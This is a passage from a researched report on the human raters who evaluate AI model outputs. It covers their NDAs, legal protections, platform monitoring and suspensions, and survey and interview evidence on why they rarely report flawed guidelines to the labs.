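These concerns justify bans on posting screenshots, unreleased outputs and a client's plans, but they don't clearly justify five years of silence about everything. Once a lab releases a model, anyone can ask it about lisinopril and see what it recommends. Guidelines are a harder case because they may show competitors how a lab defines a good answer. But Google publishes its guidelines for search raters, so a lab can sometimes publish its rules while keeping individual tasks secret.

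User privacy is a stronger reason, and it doesn't expire. If a real man with weak kidneys wrote the question about his medicine, raters should never publish his conversation. But a rater can still show what is wrong with the rule by describing the same problem with an invented patient.

Vendors also need to protect test questions. If raters pass the answers around, a high score no longer shows that someone is careful. This is a reason to stop raters from sharing live questions, but not from discussing whether a guideline makes sense. A vendor could host that discussion in its own forum and remove posts that give away answers. Appen's ban on outside chats would allow such a forum, although the Pulitzer Center reports that Appen also prohibits workers from giving one another instructions.

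Secrets of this kind don't explain why a worker shouldn't talk about her hours, pay or deadlines. *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says* (Koo, 2026) reports that Mercor supplies workers to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Mercor lets its workers review it publicly on Glassdoor, though its signed agreements could be stricter than its public policy. If a vendor with those clients can allow public reviews, it is hard to see why Sama needs to make information about its employees and operations confidential.

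Court orders make sense for some leaks. Sama paid the two workers in the audit 60,000 Kenyan shillings a month, including an allowance, so it could hardly recover the cost of a major leak from either of them, and money can't make an unreleased product secret again. But clauses 1 and 7 together also let Sama seek an order against someone who tells a union organizer how long her shifts are.

### Legal limits

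In the United States, the National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees when they discuss pay and working conditions with one another, a union or the press. An employer can't remove that right with an NDA. The law doesn't cover independent contractors, who made up about a fifth of the raters in the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity. Some contractors may legally be employees. Koo reports that a lawsuit filed in May 2026 accuses Mercor of misclassifying more than 30,000 workers as contractors.

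The law may not protect even an employee if her complaint concerns only the product. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the firing of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking their station's programs without mentioning their labor dispute. A rater has a stronger claim to protection if she connects the wrong dose with a working condition, as Stackhouse did when he warned Congress about the pace of the work.

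Some whistleblower protections cover vendor staff. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act shields anyone, including contractors, from liability under trade secret law for confidentially telling an official or a lawyer about a suspected violation of law. It doesn't protect workers who go to a newspaper, or who report a guideline that seems dangerous but not illegal. The Speak Out Act of 2022 limits NDAs only in cases of sexual harassment or assault. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, protects employees of the developer whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, but not a vendor's raters.

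The European Union's whistleblower directive is broader, covering the self-employed and people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers. Since August 2026 it has also applied to reports about breaches of the EU's AI Act. A rater would still need reasonable grounds to think the lab had broken EU law, and a preference for confident answers may not count as a breach. It is also unclear how much the directive would help a rater in Nairobi whose vendor stopped giving her work.

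## How platforms use worker IDs, hidden clients and suspension

Even if a rater's contract lets her object to a guideline, she has to do so through the platform's software. How the platform handles accounts and messages determines whether anyone at the lab can reply to her and how easily the vendor can cut off her work.

### What a worker ID gives away

The best-documented worker IDs come from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where clients posted small paid tasks, such as labeling images for AI training. The marketplace closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to its *Closure FAQs* (2026). Each worker had an ID made of letters and numbers that was the same for every client. Clients saw this ID instead of a name next to each answer.

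Amazon itself held much more information about workers. Turkopticon's *Managed by code* (2023), a report by Mechanical Turk workers and academics, describes accounts that recorded the share of a worker's tasks that clients had approved, along with any details the worker had supplied about age, gender, race and education. Some records were out of date. Amazon still listed one worker as living in Virginia 16 months after they had moved to California. Clients used location to decide who could take a task, and Amazon's software could flag an account as suspicious if the worker's recorded and detected locations didn't match.

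The IDs were also less anonymous than they looked. In *Mechanical Turk is Not Anonymous* (2013), Matthew Lease and colleagues showed that Amazon used the same ID for a worker's account and her public Amazon customer profile. Anyone with her ID could look up the profile and read whatever she had left public, such as product reviews, a wish list or her name. The Verge's *Amazon Mechanical Turk workers not as anonymous as they think* reported that half of the workers had public profiles, and that many believed their work was anonymous. A worker who complained to a client under her ID therefore risked being identified, perhaps without knowing it.

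A Mechanical Turk worker ID could lead a client to the worker's Amazon wish list, but this was easy to fix. CloudResearch's *Anonymize Mechanical Turk Worker IDs* describes a feature that encrypted the IDs in a client's results, so the client saw a code like TP_1UPKSI2WHSJ4 instead. A code that stays the same from task to task is as useful to a client as the original ID, but doesn't lead to the wish list.

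### Who can write to whom

Mechanical Turk let workers and clients contact each other directly. In *Communicate with workers*, Amazon told clients that workers could email them with questions or comments, and that clients could message any worker whose work they had accepted or rejected. Amazon encouraged good relations but left replies up to the client.

Some clients never replied to workers. One worker quoted by Turkopticon had about 57 tasks rejected by the same client, wrote repeatedly to ask what had gone wrong, and still had no answer six weeks after the rejections. The worker asked, for example, whether a blurry photo of a tiger still counted if the worker could make out the tiger. A client should want to hear about this kind of gap in its guidelines, and the worker could write to the client directly instead of going through a vendor.

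Prolific, a marketplace used mainly for academic studies and increasingly for AI work, also lets researchers and participants message each other. The researcher sees an ID, and Prolific checks the participant's identity documents. On Outlier, raters write to Outlier's own support and project staff. GlobalLogic and Telus employ many of their raters and have them work on Google's platform, where they get no reply to what they write in the comment box.

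| System | Can the rater write to the client? | Can the client reply? | Does she know who the client is? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk (until 2026) | Yes, by email | Yes, if it wants to | She sees an account name, which may be invented |
| Prolific | Yes, through the site | Yes, to her ID | Usually, by the researcher's name |
| Outlier | Only through Outlier's staff | Only through Outlier's staff | Often not |
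| GlobalLogic and Telus | Only in the task's comment box | Only through the employer | Yes, Google |

Feedback from Outlier's raters may reach the lab indirectly, through Scale AI. Scale's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which covers Outlier, allows the company to share a rater's "commentary, questions, and feedback" about a task with the customer who commissioned it. Scale could forward a note about lisinopril, for example, but the policy doesn't require this.

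### Hidden clients

Outlier often hides the client behind a code name, which closes off a way of reporting problems that an NDA might allow. A rater who knew which lab had written the lisinopril rule could try its public chatbot at home. If it recommended a bad dose, she could report the answer as any user might, without mentioning her job. Without the lab's name, she could only try the most popular chatbots and hope that one of them was the lab's.

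Clients on Mechanical Turk could also hide their identities, and some abused this. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Krystal Kauffman and Adrienne Williams describe a company, AI Insights, that posted more than 70,000 tasks in August 2022. It rejected all the work without explanation, which let it keep the answers without paying. Amazon declined to intervene, and the company came back under a new name. Kauffman is an organizer for Turkopticon and so not neutral, but Turkopticon's report includes similar accounts from several workers.

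Workers also lost future jobs because of the rejections, since most clients wanted an approval rate of at least 99%. At that rate, a worker needs 99 approved tasks to offset each rejection, so offsetting 57 rejections takes 5,643 approvals. A client that disliked a worker's questions could reject her work and do her lasting damage, and neither she nor Amazon could easily prove why the client had rejected it.

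### What the vendor can see

The lab may see little more than a rater's ID number, but the vendor has detailed information about who its raters are. Scale's policy allows it and its contractor Persona to collect selfies and images of government ID at sign-up and "at regular intervals thereafter," and to measure the rater's face from these images. Scale can keep the verification data for up to two years after the rater last uses the service.

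The policy also allows Scale to give customers a rater's name, location, education and work history, to match her with projects or show that it has confirmed her identity. It is unclear how often Scale does this. When it does, the rater may still not know the lab's name.

The privacy group noyb, based in Vienna, alleges that the monitoring goes further. On October 27, 2026 it filed five complaints against Scale under the GDPR, which it summarized in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*. Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, reports that noyb filed each one for an individual Outlier worker: two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. The complaints make three allegations:

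- **Tracking.** Outlier's site allegedly sent data about raters to outside companies while they worked. EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) describes a recording of one Dutch worker's network traffic on May 22, 2026, which showed connections to trackers associated with LinkedIn, Google and others. The French complaint alleges that one of the tools, Fullstory, logged cursor movements and keyboard input.
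- **Biometric checks.** Raters allegedly had to go through repeated identity checks by Persona, including video of their faces.
- **Unanswered requests.** Scale allegedly failed to answer workers who asked for the personal data it held about them. Popular AI (2026), in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*, puts the number of these workers at four.

Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate." It told Reuters that it discloses its practices and that they require raters' consent. It said it uses the tools to verify identities, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately. As of late October, no regulator had ruled on the complaints.

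Scale does have a fraud problem. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts, which are valuable because Outlier pays much more in Europe than in poorer countries. Without identity checks, a lab that paid for a German pharmacist's opinion on lisinopril could get someone else's opinion instead. Catching people who use bought accounts can justify face checks, but it is harder to see why it would require sending data to LinkedIn.

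The allegations don't include a claim that Scale used the data to find raters who complained. Still, a rater who believes her vendor can record what she types may not want to draft a complaint at work or look up a union in another tab. Some Outlier projects do record raters' screens. Popular AI summarizes an August 2026 notice that allows Scale to capture the screen about once a minute, including other tabs and notifications. Scale normally deletes these images after seven days. Raters can refuse the monitoring and stay on Outlier, but they can't do paid sessions on projects that require it.

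The alleged failure to answer data requests may matter more for reporting than the trackers do. The African moderators used requests like these to recover their contracts and NDAs. If Scale answers such requests, a rater who thinks it penalized her for complaining could use the same right to find out what it has on file about her.

### How a suspension works

Removal often begins with an automatic flag, which a vendor's software may raise for low accuracy, slow work, a login from an unexpected place or something on a screen capture. According to the notice that Popular AI summarizes, Outlier can suspend an account or withhold pay after an automated detection, and in severe cases one capture may be enough.

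A former Outlier worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that they logged in one February and found a notice that their account had been suspended for violating the community guidelines. The worker emailed support and got what looked like a template reply that didn't address the case. There was no formal way to appeal. The worker assumed the job was over and sent a favorite manager a friendly goodbye, without asking for help. After the worker had gone three months without work or pay, the manager wrote back, "I'm gonna get you back," and had the account restored.

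The worker concluded that automated flagging had been the only reason. That is plausible, but the manager may have known of another reason and disregarded it. Either way, the worker got back in through a personal connection. A rater whom nobody at the vendor knew by name would have received only the template.

Turkopticon describes a similar case on Mechanical Turk, in which Amazon's software flagged a worker's account because she and her son had both logged in over the same home wifi. She lost access to her account and earnings for two weeks. Amazon didn't respond to her appeal until Turkopticon took up the case, then admitted the mistake. Computer Weekly's *Amazon Mechanical Turk workers suspended without explanation* reports that hundreds of workers also lost access from May 16, 2024, probably because of a fault in Amazon's payment system.

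A rater can also lose her income without a suspension. Scale uses records of raters' activity to decide which tasks to suggest to them, so a rater may find her dashboard empty. One Outlier worker complained to the union's researchers of "being told you are on a project without work" and being unable to move to another.

### Punished for speaking, or for poor scores?

Suppose the rater in the lisinopril case complains about the rule on Monday and loses her account on Friday. Someone annoyed by the complaint may have suspended her. But if she also refused to follow the rule, she will have failed any test questions based on it, and the time she spent typing comments will have made her look slow. Turkopticon also infers from Amazon's patents that Mechanical Turk compared workers' answers with one another to help identify "bad actors." Patents don't prove that a company uses a method, but if a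 platform did compare answers this way, a rater who was right when the others were wrong would look suspicious.

Vendors rarely explain why they suspend workers. Krista Pawloski, a Mechanical Turk worker who has been suspended, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the platform justified its silence as a way to stop scammers. A detailed explanation could help someone running fake accounts learn how they were caught. However, a vendor could say that a suspension was for low accuracy or a suspicious login without revealing how it detected the problem.

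Even a large group of raters would struggle to tell whether a vendor was retaliating against people who complained. Suppose that 3% of all raters lose their accounts each month because of poor scores or false alarms, and that the vendor retaliates by closing the accounts of another 2% of those who complain. Of 1,000 raters who complained, about 50 would lose their accounts that month, 30 of them for unrelated reasons, but all 50 might suspect retaliation. Reliably detecting the difference between 3% and 5% would require comparing about 1,500 raters who had complained with 1,500 who hadn't. A large vendor could do this with its own records in an afternoon, but raters would first have to find one another.

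The Outlier and wifi cases show that vendors can suspend people by mistake and leave them without an explanation. Neither case involved a known complaint about a guideline, so they don't show that vendors punish raters for complaining about guidelines.

Scale's privacy policy lists "feedback and support information" among the data that Scale may use to address violations of its rules. That wording covers a rater's own complaint, so it won't reassure a rater who fears retaliation. Scale probably included it because people report cheating through support and the company needs to act on those reports.

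### Pseudonyms that help people speak

Raters have good reasons to want pseudonyms. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) found that Mechanical Turk workers often gave false answers to personal questions when worried about privacy, and nearly half admitted to lying about their demographics. Asking raters who they are can thus make the data worse. A pseudonym also makes it harder for a client to discount a medical objection because of the rater's name or country, and it stops an angry client from tracing the rater outside work.

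A worker ID gives only some of this protection. Turkopticon, which was independent of Amazon and began as a site for reviewing Mechanical Turk's clients, gave workers a name separate from their ID. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* traces the site to a 2008 class project whose creators couldn't understand why Amazon had no system for rating clients.

Workers reviewed clients under pseudonyms and scored them on pay, fairness, how quickly they approved work and how well they responded to messages. A browser add-on displayed the average scores beside each client's tasks, so workers could check them before accepting a task. A client who ignored questions about unclear images could get a low score for communication and lose workers. Neither the client nor Amazon could easily tell who had written a review unless its details identified the worker. Other users could flag or comment on reviews, which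 offered some protection against false ones.

Workers also used the reviews to enforce rules they wanted clients to follow. Under guidelines on Turkopticon's blog (2014), academic researchers were not to demand workers' real names, email addresses or birth dates. Researchers who did so could expect bad reviews and reports to Amazon. Turkopticon's *Communication with requester* gave workers a template for sending the guidelines to a researcher and asking for a signature.

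But Turkopticon couldn't make clients read its reviews. In 2014, email alerts for clients were still only a planned feature, so a client had to visit the site to learn that workers found its instructions confusing. A client with bad scores could also start again under a new name, as AI Insights did. A worker who wanted a rejection reversed had to give up her pseudonym by telling the client which tasks were hers. Turkopticon got the worker with the shared wifi back into her account by approaching Amazon as an organization rather than by posting a review.

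The same thing would be hard to build for Outlier. Mechanical Turk's workers could see which account had posted a task and could discuss the task in public. Outlier's raters would often have only a code name to review, and their contracts forbid them to describe the project.

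## What surveys and interviews find

Contracts and software determine what raters may say and to whom. Researchers have to survey or interview raters to learn what they do when they think a guideline is wrong.

### A survey of American raters

AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. They tested the questionnaire on union members, then distributed it through social media and worker networks. Respondents named 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize. The results came out in September 2025.

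| Topic | What respondents said |
|---|---|
| Standards for staying in good standing | 14% found them completely clear, 50% somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear |
| Suspension | 31% had experienced one, and 88% of those got no pay while it lasted |
| Time limits | 69% had to meet AETs, and more than half of those felt the AETs were often too short for accurate work |
| Skipping or escalating tasks for lack of time | More than 60% did so at least once in a while, including 33% who did so every week |
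| Tasks without adequate training | 87% received them |

AWU-CWA and TechEquity write that these workers "regularly" get tasks they aren't trained for, but their 87% figure includes the 37% of respondents who said it happened "sometimes," meaning at least once a month. Only 46% said it happened several times a week or more. The three listed frequencies add up to 83%, so the 87% seems to be everyone except the 13% who answered "never."

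These conditions make it harder to report a problem. A rater who doesn't know what keeps her in good standing can't tell whether a complaint, or the fifteen minutes she spends writing it, will count against her. She has to guess q from the earlier calculation, the chance that reporting gets her removed.

The figure for skipped and escalated tasks comes closest to measuring reports, but it counts the two together. A rater who escalates the lisinopril pair passes it to someone who might notice the rule behind it, while a rater who skips it leaves it for the next rater. The figure also covers only tasks that raters gave up for lack of time.

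AWU-CWA and TechEquity don't say how often raters reported a bad guideline, whom they told or what happened next. They also don't say how many of the suspended workers had complained about anything beforehand. The survey therefore shows that many raters work in conditions where theory predicts they will stay silent, but it doesn't measure how often they do. It would have helped to ask raters whether they had seen a guideline they believed was wrong in the past six months, whether they told anyone, and what happened if they did or why they didn't.

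The percentages also don't describe American raters in general, because the 160 respondents selected themselves. In a random sample of that size, the 31% for suspensions would have a margin of error of about seven points. But someone who has lost three months' pay has more reason to answer a union's survey than someone who is content. If suspended raters were twice as likely to respond as others, the true rate would be about 18%, and if they were three times as likely, about 13%. The survey could also understate suspensions, because a rater who lost her account for good may have left the networks where it circulated.

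The union has an interest in the result, and the Alphabet Workers Union press release, *New Report Details Exploitative Working Conditions of U.S. Data Workers* (2025), calls on data workers to "join the fight." That is a good reason to check the headlines against the numbers. But the study also includes findings that do little to support the union's case. About half of respondents (49%) thought their training was moderately effective, and many liked the flexible hours and wanted to stay. One error understates the problem by describing the 31% who had been through a suspension as "nearly a quarter."

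### Fear of losing the work

Some raters keep quiet because they are afraid. One in Texas, who works through the staffing firm Digitive and has complex PTSD, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the worst part of rating disturbing content was having to "stay silent and not complain." The worker believed the company could let them go at any moment if they complained.

Fairwork (2025), a University of Oxford research project that scores employers on working conditions, heard similar accounts when it interviewed 32 people in Kenya and Uganda who worked for Sama or had recently left. Sama stopped doing content moderation in 2023, so its workers now do jobs much closer to rating, such as labeling data and evaluating models.

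Sama can get rid of a worker who annoys a manager without dismissing them, by letting their fixed-term contract run out. Workers between contracts go "on the bench," where they wait without pay for a renewal that may not come. They told Fairwork that this risk stopped them from speaking up. A worker whom Fairwork calls Faith said managers reminded people who raised issues that many others wanted the job.

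Equidem's *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025) is based on interviews with 113 content moderators and data labelers in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines. (Some summaries by other organizations leave out Ghana.) Altiorem's *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling* dates the interviews to August through October 2024 and reports that 42 of the interviewees worked for subcontractors of Meta, 24 for those of ByteDance and 17 for those of OpenAI. The OpenAI group, probably the closest to AI raters, made up only 15% of the total.

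Equidem concludes that NDAs silence workers and that companies punish those who speak out. Its findings also include alleged retaliation against supervisors who took the workers' side, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Migrant data workers employed by third-party cos. for multinational tech firms* (2025). If so, the harm extends well beyond those supervisors, because a rater usually takes a doubt about a guideline to her team lead first, and a lead who has seen a colleague punished for passing on bad news will pass on less of it.

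Workers can also lose a lot of money without losing their jobs. Altiorem notes that bonuses could make up as much as 70% of a worker's pay and that companies withheld them as discipline for problems with productivity and accuracy, not for complaints. But a rater with a bonus that large might hesitate to spend fifteen minutes on a report, even if she was sure she wouldn't be removed for it.

The companies dispute parts of this. OpenAI told Equidem that it had investigated and found no evidence to support the claims. Remotasks, a Scale AI platform, listed a 24-hour anonymous hotline among its safety measures. Because it is described as a safety measure, the hotline may not be much use to someone who wants to question a dosing rule.

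NDAs seem to add to the fear partly because of what managers say about them. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), which the Aapti Institute wrote for Germany's development agency, GIZ, draws on consultations with labor organizers, researchers, journalists and former moderators. Participants from Africa said managers often interpreted confidentiality clauses as forbidding even informal talk about distress, and that companies discouraged workers from discussing their distress with colleagues. This evidence is mostly secondhand, but it would explain why workers behave as if their NDAs cover more than the published terms do.

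Workers mostly mention NDAs when they explain why they can't talk to relatives, therapists or the public. Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee quote Onyango, a Kenyan labeler who kept everything "bottled inside of me" because his NDA stopped him from telling his family. When workers explain why they keep quiet in front of a manager, they talk about losing the contract, so a narrower NDA that would help Onyango would do little for Faith.

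### No one to tell, or no one who acts

Raters who aren't afraid to report a problem may still have no way to do so. For *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), Miceli and Posada studied Venezuelans working on three online platforms and the staff of an outsourcing company in Buenos Aires that they call Alamo. Between 2019 and 2021, they conducted 55 interviews with workers, managers and clients and analyzed 210 instruction documents. The platform workers couldn't send feedback to clients, and Miceli and Posada think many gaps in the instructions went unquestioned as a result.

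Gonzalo, a worker labeling hate speech, said that a sentence like "kick the latinos out" would not count as hateful under the client's rules, and that the client would mark him wrong if he disagreed. Like the rater in the lisinopril case, he understands the rule, and the scoring penalizes him for using what he knows.

Platform workers reported faults to one another. Yolima, who labeled images on another platform, said workers used Facebook and WhatsApp groups to warn each other to avoid tasks in which a bug marked correct answers as mistakes. The workers could describe the fault exactly, but nobody they told could fix it, and the client might notice only that fewer people were taking the task. Miceli and Posada recruited their Venezuelan interviewees through such groups, so the groups may matter less to other workers.

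A participant in GIZ's consultations said that workers in the Philippines also use social media to flag unethical requests and agree on what to do. Labs could learn a lot from these conversations, but workers under an NDA have good reason to keep them private.

A formal channel doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Fairwork found that Sama had a grievance procedure, a whistleblowing channel and regular meetings between workers and managers. Some workers thought the meetings were symbolic, because managers rarely followed up on what people said. One said freedom of speech existed "on paper but not in practice." Workers at Sama thus reported both fear and a sense of futility, and Fairwork doesn't say which was more common. Milliken and colleagues ranked the reasons their 40 office workers gave for staying silent, but nobody has published a comparable count for raters.

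### Assuming the client knows best

Miceli and Posada also found that some workers stay silent because they defer to the client, not because they are afraid or think speaking up is futile. When asked what they would do if they were unsure about an instruction, most workers at Alamo said they would go along with the client's opinion, because the client knew what system it was building and how it planned to sell it.

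Deferring to the client is often sensible. A client that wants "van" and "truck" in separate categories is entitled to decide where one ends and the other begins. But the client can't decide what dose of lisinopril is safe, and a worker who is used to deferring on category definitions may also defer on questions of fact.

Some training encourages this. Cecilia, who labeled images for self-driving cars, said her platform told new workers to "think like a machine and not like a human." The trainers said that if she labeled a police car as an ordinary car and the self-driving car later hit one, the mistake would be hers. This warning gives workers a strong reason to be careful, but it also suggests that errors come only from workers who depart from the instructions.

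Workers may also know too little about a project to see what is wrong with it. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) is based on 24 interviews, most of them with people at annotation companies in Buenos Aires and Sofia. In one project in Sofia, annotators outlined the damage in photographs of cars. Ali chose the annotators, explained the instructions, answered questions on Slack and checked the results every day, but he didn't know why the client wanted the pictures labeled. He told the researchers, "I don't ask about this." Only the company's founder had a rough idea that the client was developing an app for insurance claims.

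Ali could have noticed a confusing instruction, but he had no way to tell whether following a clear one would lead to a bad app. The rater in the lisinopril case can better judge the consequences of her work because she can see that patients might read the answer. Anonymity and protection from retaliation would not help someone in Ali's position, who would need his client to tell him what the labels were for.

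The two studies by Miceli and her co-authors draw partly on the same people, so they support each other less than two independent studies would. Interviewees code-named Nati, Eva, Jeff and Dean appear in both, with matching jobs and locations.

### Objections that managers hear and reject

Raters sometimes object, and managers sometimes turn them down. A former Outlier worker with business expertise told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a reviewer without that expertise had marked down their answer. Outlier had an appeal process, but appeals took work, and managers often told people to raise their average by submitting more good tasks instead, because "it's a numbers game."

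A manager has some reason to say this, since one unfair score barely changes an average. The advice helps the worker's record but doesn't correct the mistaken judgment, and the same reviewer can keep marking down other people's correct answers.

Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer at the contractor Accenture who works on Google projects, said her team seemed to spend a quarter of its day answering the client's complaints about errors. The client wanted proof that its own AI tool had introduced them, so the writers searched each document's version history, then had to fix the errors anyway. The client did receive detailed reports about a faulty tool, but it had asked for them to settle who was to blame.

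A worker at Sama said management answered calls for higher pay or shorter hours with "You have a choice; you can quit." Management might respond differently to a doubt about a guideline, because a pay rise would cost Sama money, while a guideline belongs to the client. A manager might be more willing to pass the question on, or might have no power to answer it.

A reporting channel can work even when the lab rejects a complaint. If the lab told the lisinopril rater that another team checks every dose, it would have heard her and might be right to keep the rule. To judge a rejection, a researcher has to know who was correct, but an interview with the worker gives only the worker's side. For example, AWU-CWA and TechEquity don't include the Outlier reviewer's account.

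Rothschild, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer a partial check in *The Problems with Proxies* because they interviewed clients. With a class of graduate students, they spoke to 52 people who posted data tasks on platforms such as Mechanical Turk, Appen and Clickworker. Many of the clients had naive or untested ideas about who the workers were and what they could do. They used improvised qualification tests to choose workers, which often overlooked relevant expertise, and when they mentioned workers at all, they typically blamed "bad actors" for bad data.

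This finding supports the workers' complaints about ignored expertise without relying on people who have a grievance. A client who sees dissent mainly as a sign of carelessness will probably filter it out before asking whether the dissenter knows something. But many of these clients used open marketplaces, and some were academics. A lab that pays a vendor to recruit pharmacists may be much more interested in their opinions.

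### Where reports get through

Relations at Alamo were much better than on the Venezuelan platforms. Its largest client, an e-commerce company, wrote instructions jointly with Alamo's project managers and team leaders, who then answered workers' questions. When reviewers or team leaders found inconsistencies, they went back to the instructions or contacted the client. Alamo also sent clients a monthly report that included the problems it had encountered. Nati, an Alamo quality analyst, said some clients insisted on the report but never looked at it, while others used it to brief their leadership.

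Even so, Miceli and Posada conclude that workers' concerns at Alamo "hardly ever reach requesters," meaning the clients. Both findings could be true. Managers have good reason to forward questions that are holding up the work, such as which label to use for an unusual vehicle, but much less reason to tell their most important client that it is asking for the wrong thing. The lisinopril complaint might then get through if the rater phrased it as a question about how to score medical items, but not if she said the rule was dangerous.

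Alamo's workers also had unusually secure jobs. They had organized to become permanent staff with a fixed salary and benefits, and in 2019 they were negotiating over remote work and healthcare. This fits Hirschman's idea that people who stay have more reason to speak. But Alamo recruited from very poor neighborhoods and preferred applicants with few other prospects, so its workers would have found it hard to leave.

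Clients do revise their guidelines. One client in Miceli and Posada's collection revised its labels for street scenes to cover people lying on benches. Another had sent out videos with instructions written for still images, and rewrote the instructions after workers got confused. A fact checker in Florida complained to AWU-CWA and TechEquity that three or four revisions had arrived back to back and wasted hundreds of hours of work. The worker guessed that 75% of poor or unusable work came from poor instructions. The clients on these projects may have learned about the faults in their instructions from bad data rather than from anything raters wrote.

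Sama told Fairwork it would keep workers' grievance histories out of decisions about renewing contracts and would share grievance figures with workers every year. Fairwork withheld credit for both promises until it could see results. That caution is reasonable, since Fairwork could not confirm that Sama had carried out seven of the 24 commitments it made in 2023. If Sama keeps proper records, it could eventually produce better evidence by checking whether workers who complain lose their contracts more often than those who don't.

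### Who talks to researchers

Interviews reach people who are willing to talk, which is a serious drawback when studying workers who stay silent. The Data Workers' Inquiry, the project behind the account of the worker who misled her therapist, is an especially clear example. Miceli, Dinika and colleagues explain in *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers' Epistemic Authority in AI Research* that the project paid 25 data workers from ten countries €35 an hour between 2023 and 2025 to investigate their own workplaces. These workers interviewed or surveyed coworkers and produced 21 works, including reports, comics and films. The project accepted only people already somewhat involved in organizing, partly because they knew more about handling the risks.

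A group selected this way can't show how many workers stay silent, but it does show the precautions that speaking publicly can require, such as withholding the worker's name or the company's. Three people who moderated Meta's platforms for Telus Digital in Germany made a podcast that named both companies, despite strict NDAs. They used pseudonyms, had their voices distorted and spoke German so that their accents in English wouldn't give them away. Lawyers reviewed the podcast before its release. Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, a Venezuelan data worker living in Colombia, put her own name on an animated film about her work, but she and her peers decided not to name the platforms or their clients.

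NDAs also restrict researchers. Miceli and her co-authors had to sign them before starting fieldwork at the companies in Buenos Aires and Sofia, so they could not identify clients. Readers therefore can't ask the clients for their side or check whether a guideline was wrong.

Raters' accounts of unanswered messages deserve more trust than their accounts of retaliation or of reports that had no effect. A rater knows whether she complained and whether anyone replied, but she is much less likely to know why her contract ended or whether an unanswered message changed a guideline months later.

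A survey of a vendor's entire workforce would reach people who never answer a union's post or a researcher's call. But if the vendor ran it, workers who feared losing their contracts might say they were satisfied. An outside organization could avoid both problems if the vendor let it contact every worker and never saw the individual answers. Fairwork sought approval for a company-wide survey at Sama but didn't get it.

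## Google's contracted raters, 2023 to 2026

Interviews rarely show what happened to a complaint after a rater made it. The disputes over Google's raters are better documented because they produced recordings, labor board filings and replies from Google.

### The letter to Congress

Ed Stackhouse had rated for Google for about ten years when he wrote to a Senate hearing on AI in May 2023. He warned that the pace of work could make Bard "faulty" and "dangerous." His letter was mainly about a fault in how Google tested its product, and partly about pay and conditions. He also told Alba that an automated system flagged raters for working too slowly. Google disputed this and said Appen handled all performance reviews.

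Appen then dismissed him and five others. Alphabet Workers Union's *Workers Behind Google Search & Bard Results Illegally Fired for Speaking Out* (2023) announced a charge filed on June 14 with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) against Google and Appen as joint employers. The union alleged retaliation, a ban on discussing the dismissals in public and threats that wages might fall if workers unionized. Nine days later Appen told all six they would get their jobs back, with back pay.

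Appen had blamed "business conditions," but the raters told Alba they had just received several emails offering bonuses for working longer hours on AI products. Those emails and the quick reversal make the official reason hard to believe, but reinstatement does not establish retaliation. The NLRB docket, *Google LLC and Appen as Joint Employers* (2023), was still open in April 2025 and listed nothing after the original charge.

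According to Alphabet Workers Union's *Huge Win for Google Workers Union* (2023), the six received a copy of an unsigned NDA on May 31, minutes before Appen fired them, though Alba places the firings in June. The union doesn't explain what the document was for. It argued more generally that workers were discouraged from talking even to Google workers on other teams, and that NDAs discouraged thousands of raters from speaking about their conditions, although Stackhouse had done so.

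Stackhouse's warning about speed took longer to get a response. On September 13, 2023, members of Congress wrote to nine AI companies, including Google (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, *Rep. Jayapal, Sen. Markey Lead Colleagues in Demanding Answers from AI Companies*, 2023). In the letter (Office of Sen. Edward Markey, 2023), they pointed out that workers who were supposed to screen out dangerous chatbot answers might have little time to assess them. Stackhouse had driven from North Carolina to Washington to make his case to lawmakers, and in *Statement from Ed Stackhouse, Google rater, AI worker* (2023) he urged them to trust Google's workers over Google.

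A concern like his reached Google four months later, through Congress. The lawmakers could use their letter to ask questions, but not to make Google lengthen a deadline.

### Other complaints in 2023

The instructions Alba saw in July 2023 also covered how much inaccuracy raters should tolerate. In a sample answer to "Who is Michael Jackson?", the chatbot dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988. The guidelines called this "verifiably incorrect" but minor in the context of the question. Alex Hanna, a former Google AI ethicist, told Alba that getting basic facts wrong was still troubling.

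Google's rule is defensible for Michael Jackson, since a wrong film date matters little to someone asking who he was. It would be dangerous if a rater treated a wrong dose of lisinopril as equally minor. Raters therefore need to know which errors count as minor, but those Alba interviewed could ask Google only through a comment box, and they never got a reply.

Accenture, a Google vendor, had workers write creative responses for Bard, then briefly reassigned them to review obscene and graphic prompts. After one worker complained to Accenture's human resources department, the project abruptly ended for the American team, while some of their counterparts in Manila kept working on Bard. The complaint seems to have led to the decision, but Accenture wouldn't discuss the matter, so there may have been another cause. If the complaint was the cause, it spared the worker from the task, but colleagues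 who needed the hours may have concluded that complaining could end their work.

### How raters won higher pay

Raters had already had more success with a demand for higher pay. CWA, the union's parent organization, describes a petition in May 2022 followed by a meeting with management in October. Michigan Public (2023) reports that the union also published an open letter to Raghavan, a Google executive, in May. On December 28, Appen announced the first raise in the history of RaterLabs, its subsidiary for Google work. According to CODE-CWA's *In Response to Worker Demands*, pay rose from a minimum of $10 an hour to $14 or $14.50, depending on experience, on January 1, 2023.

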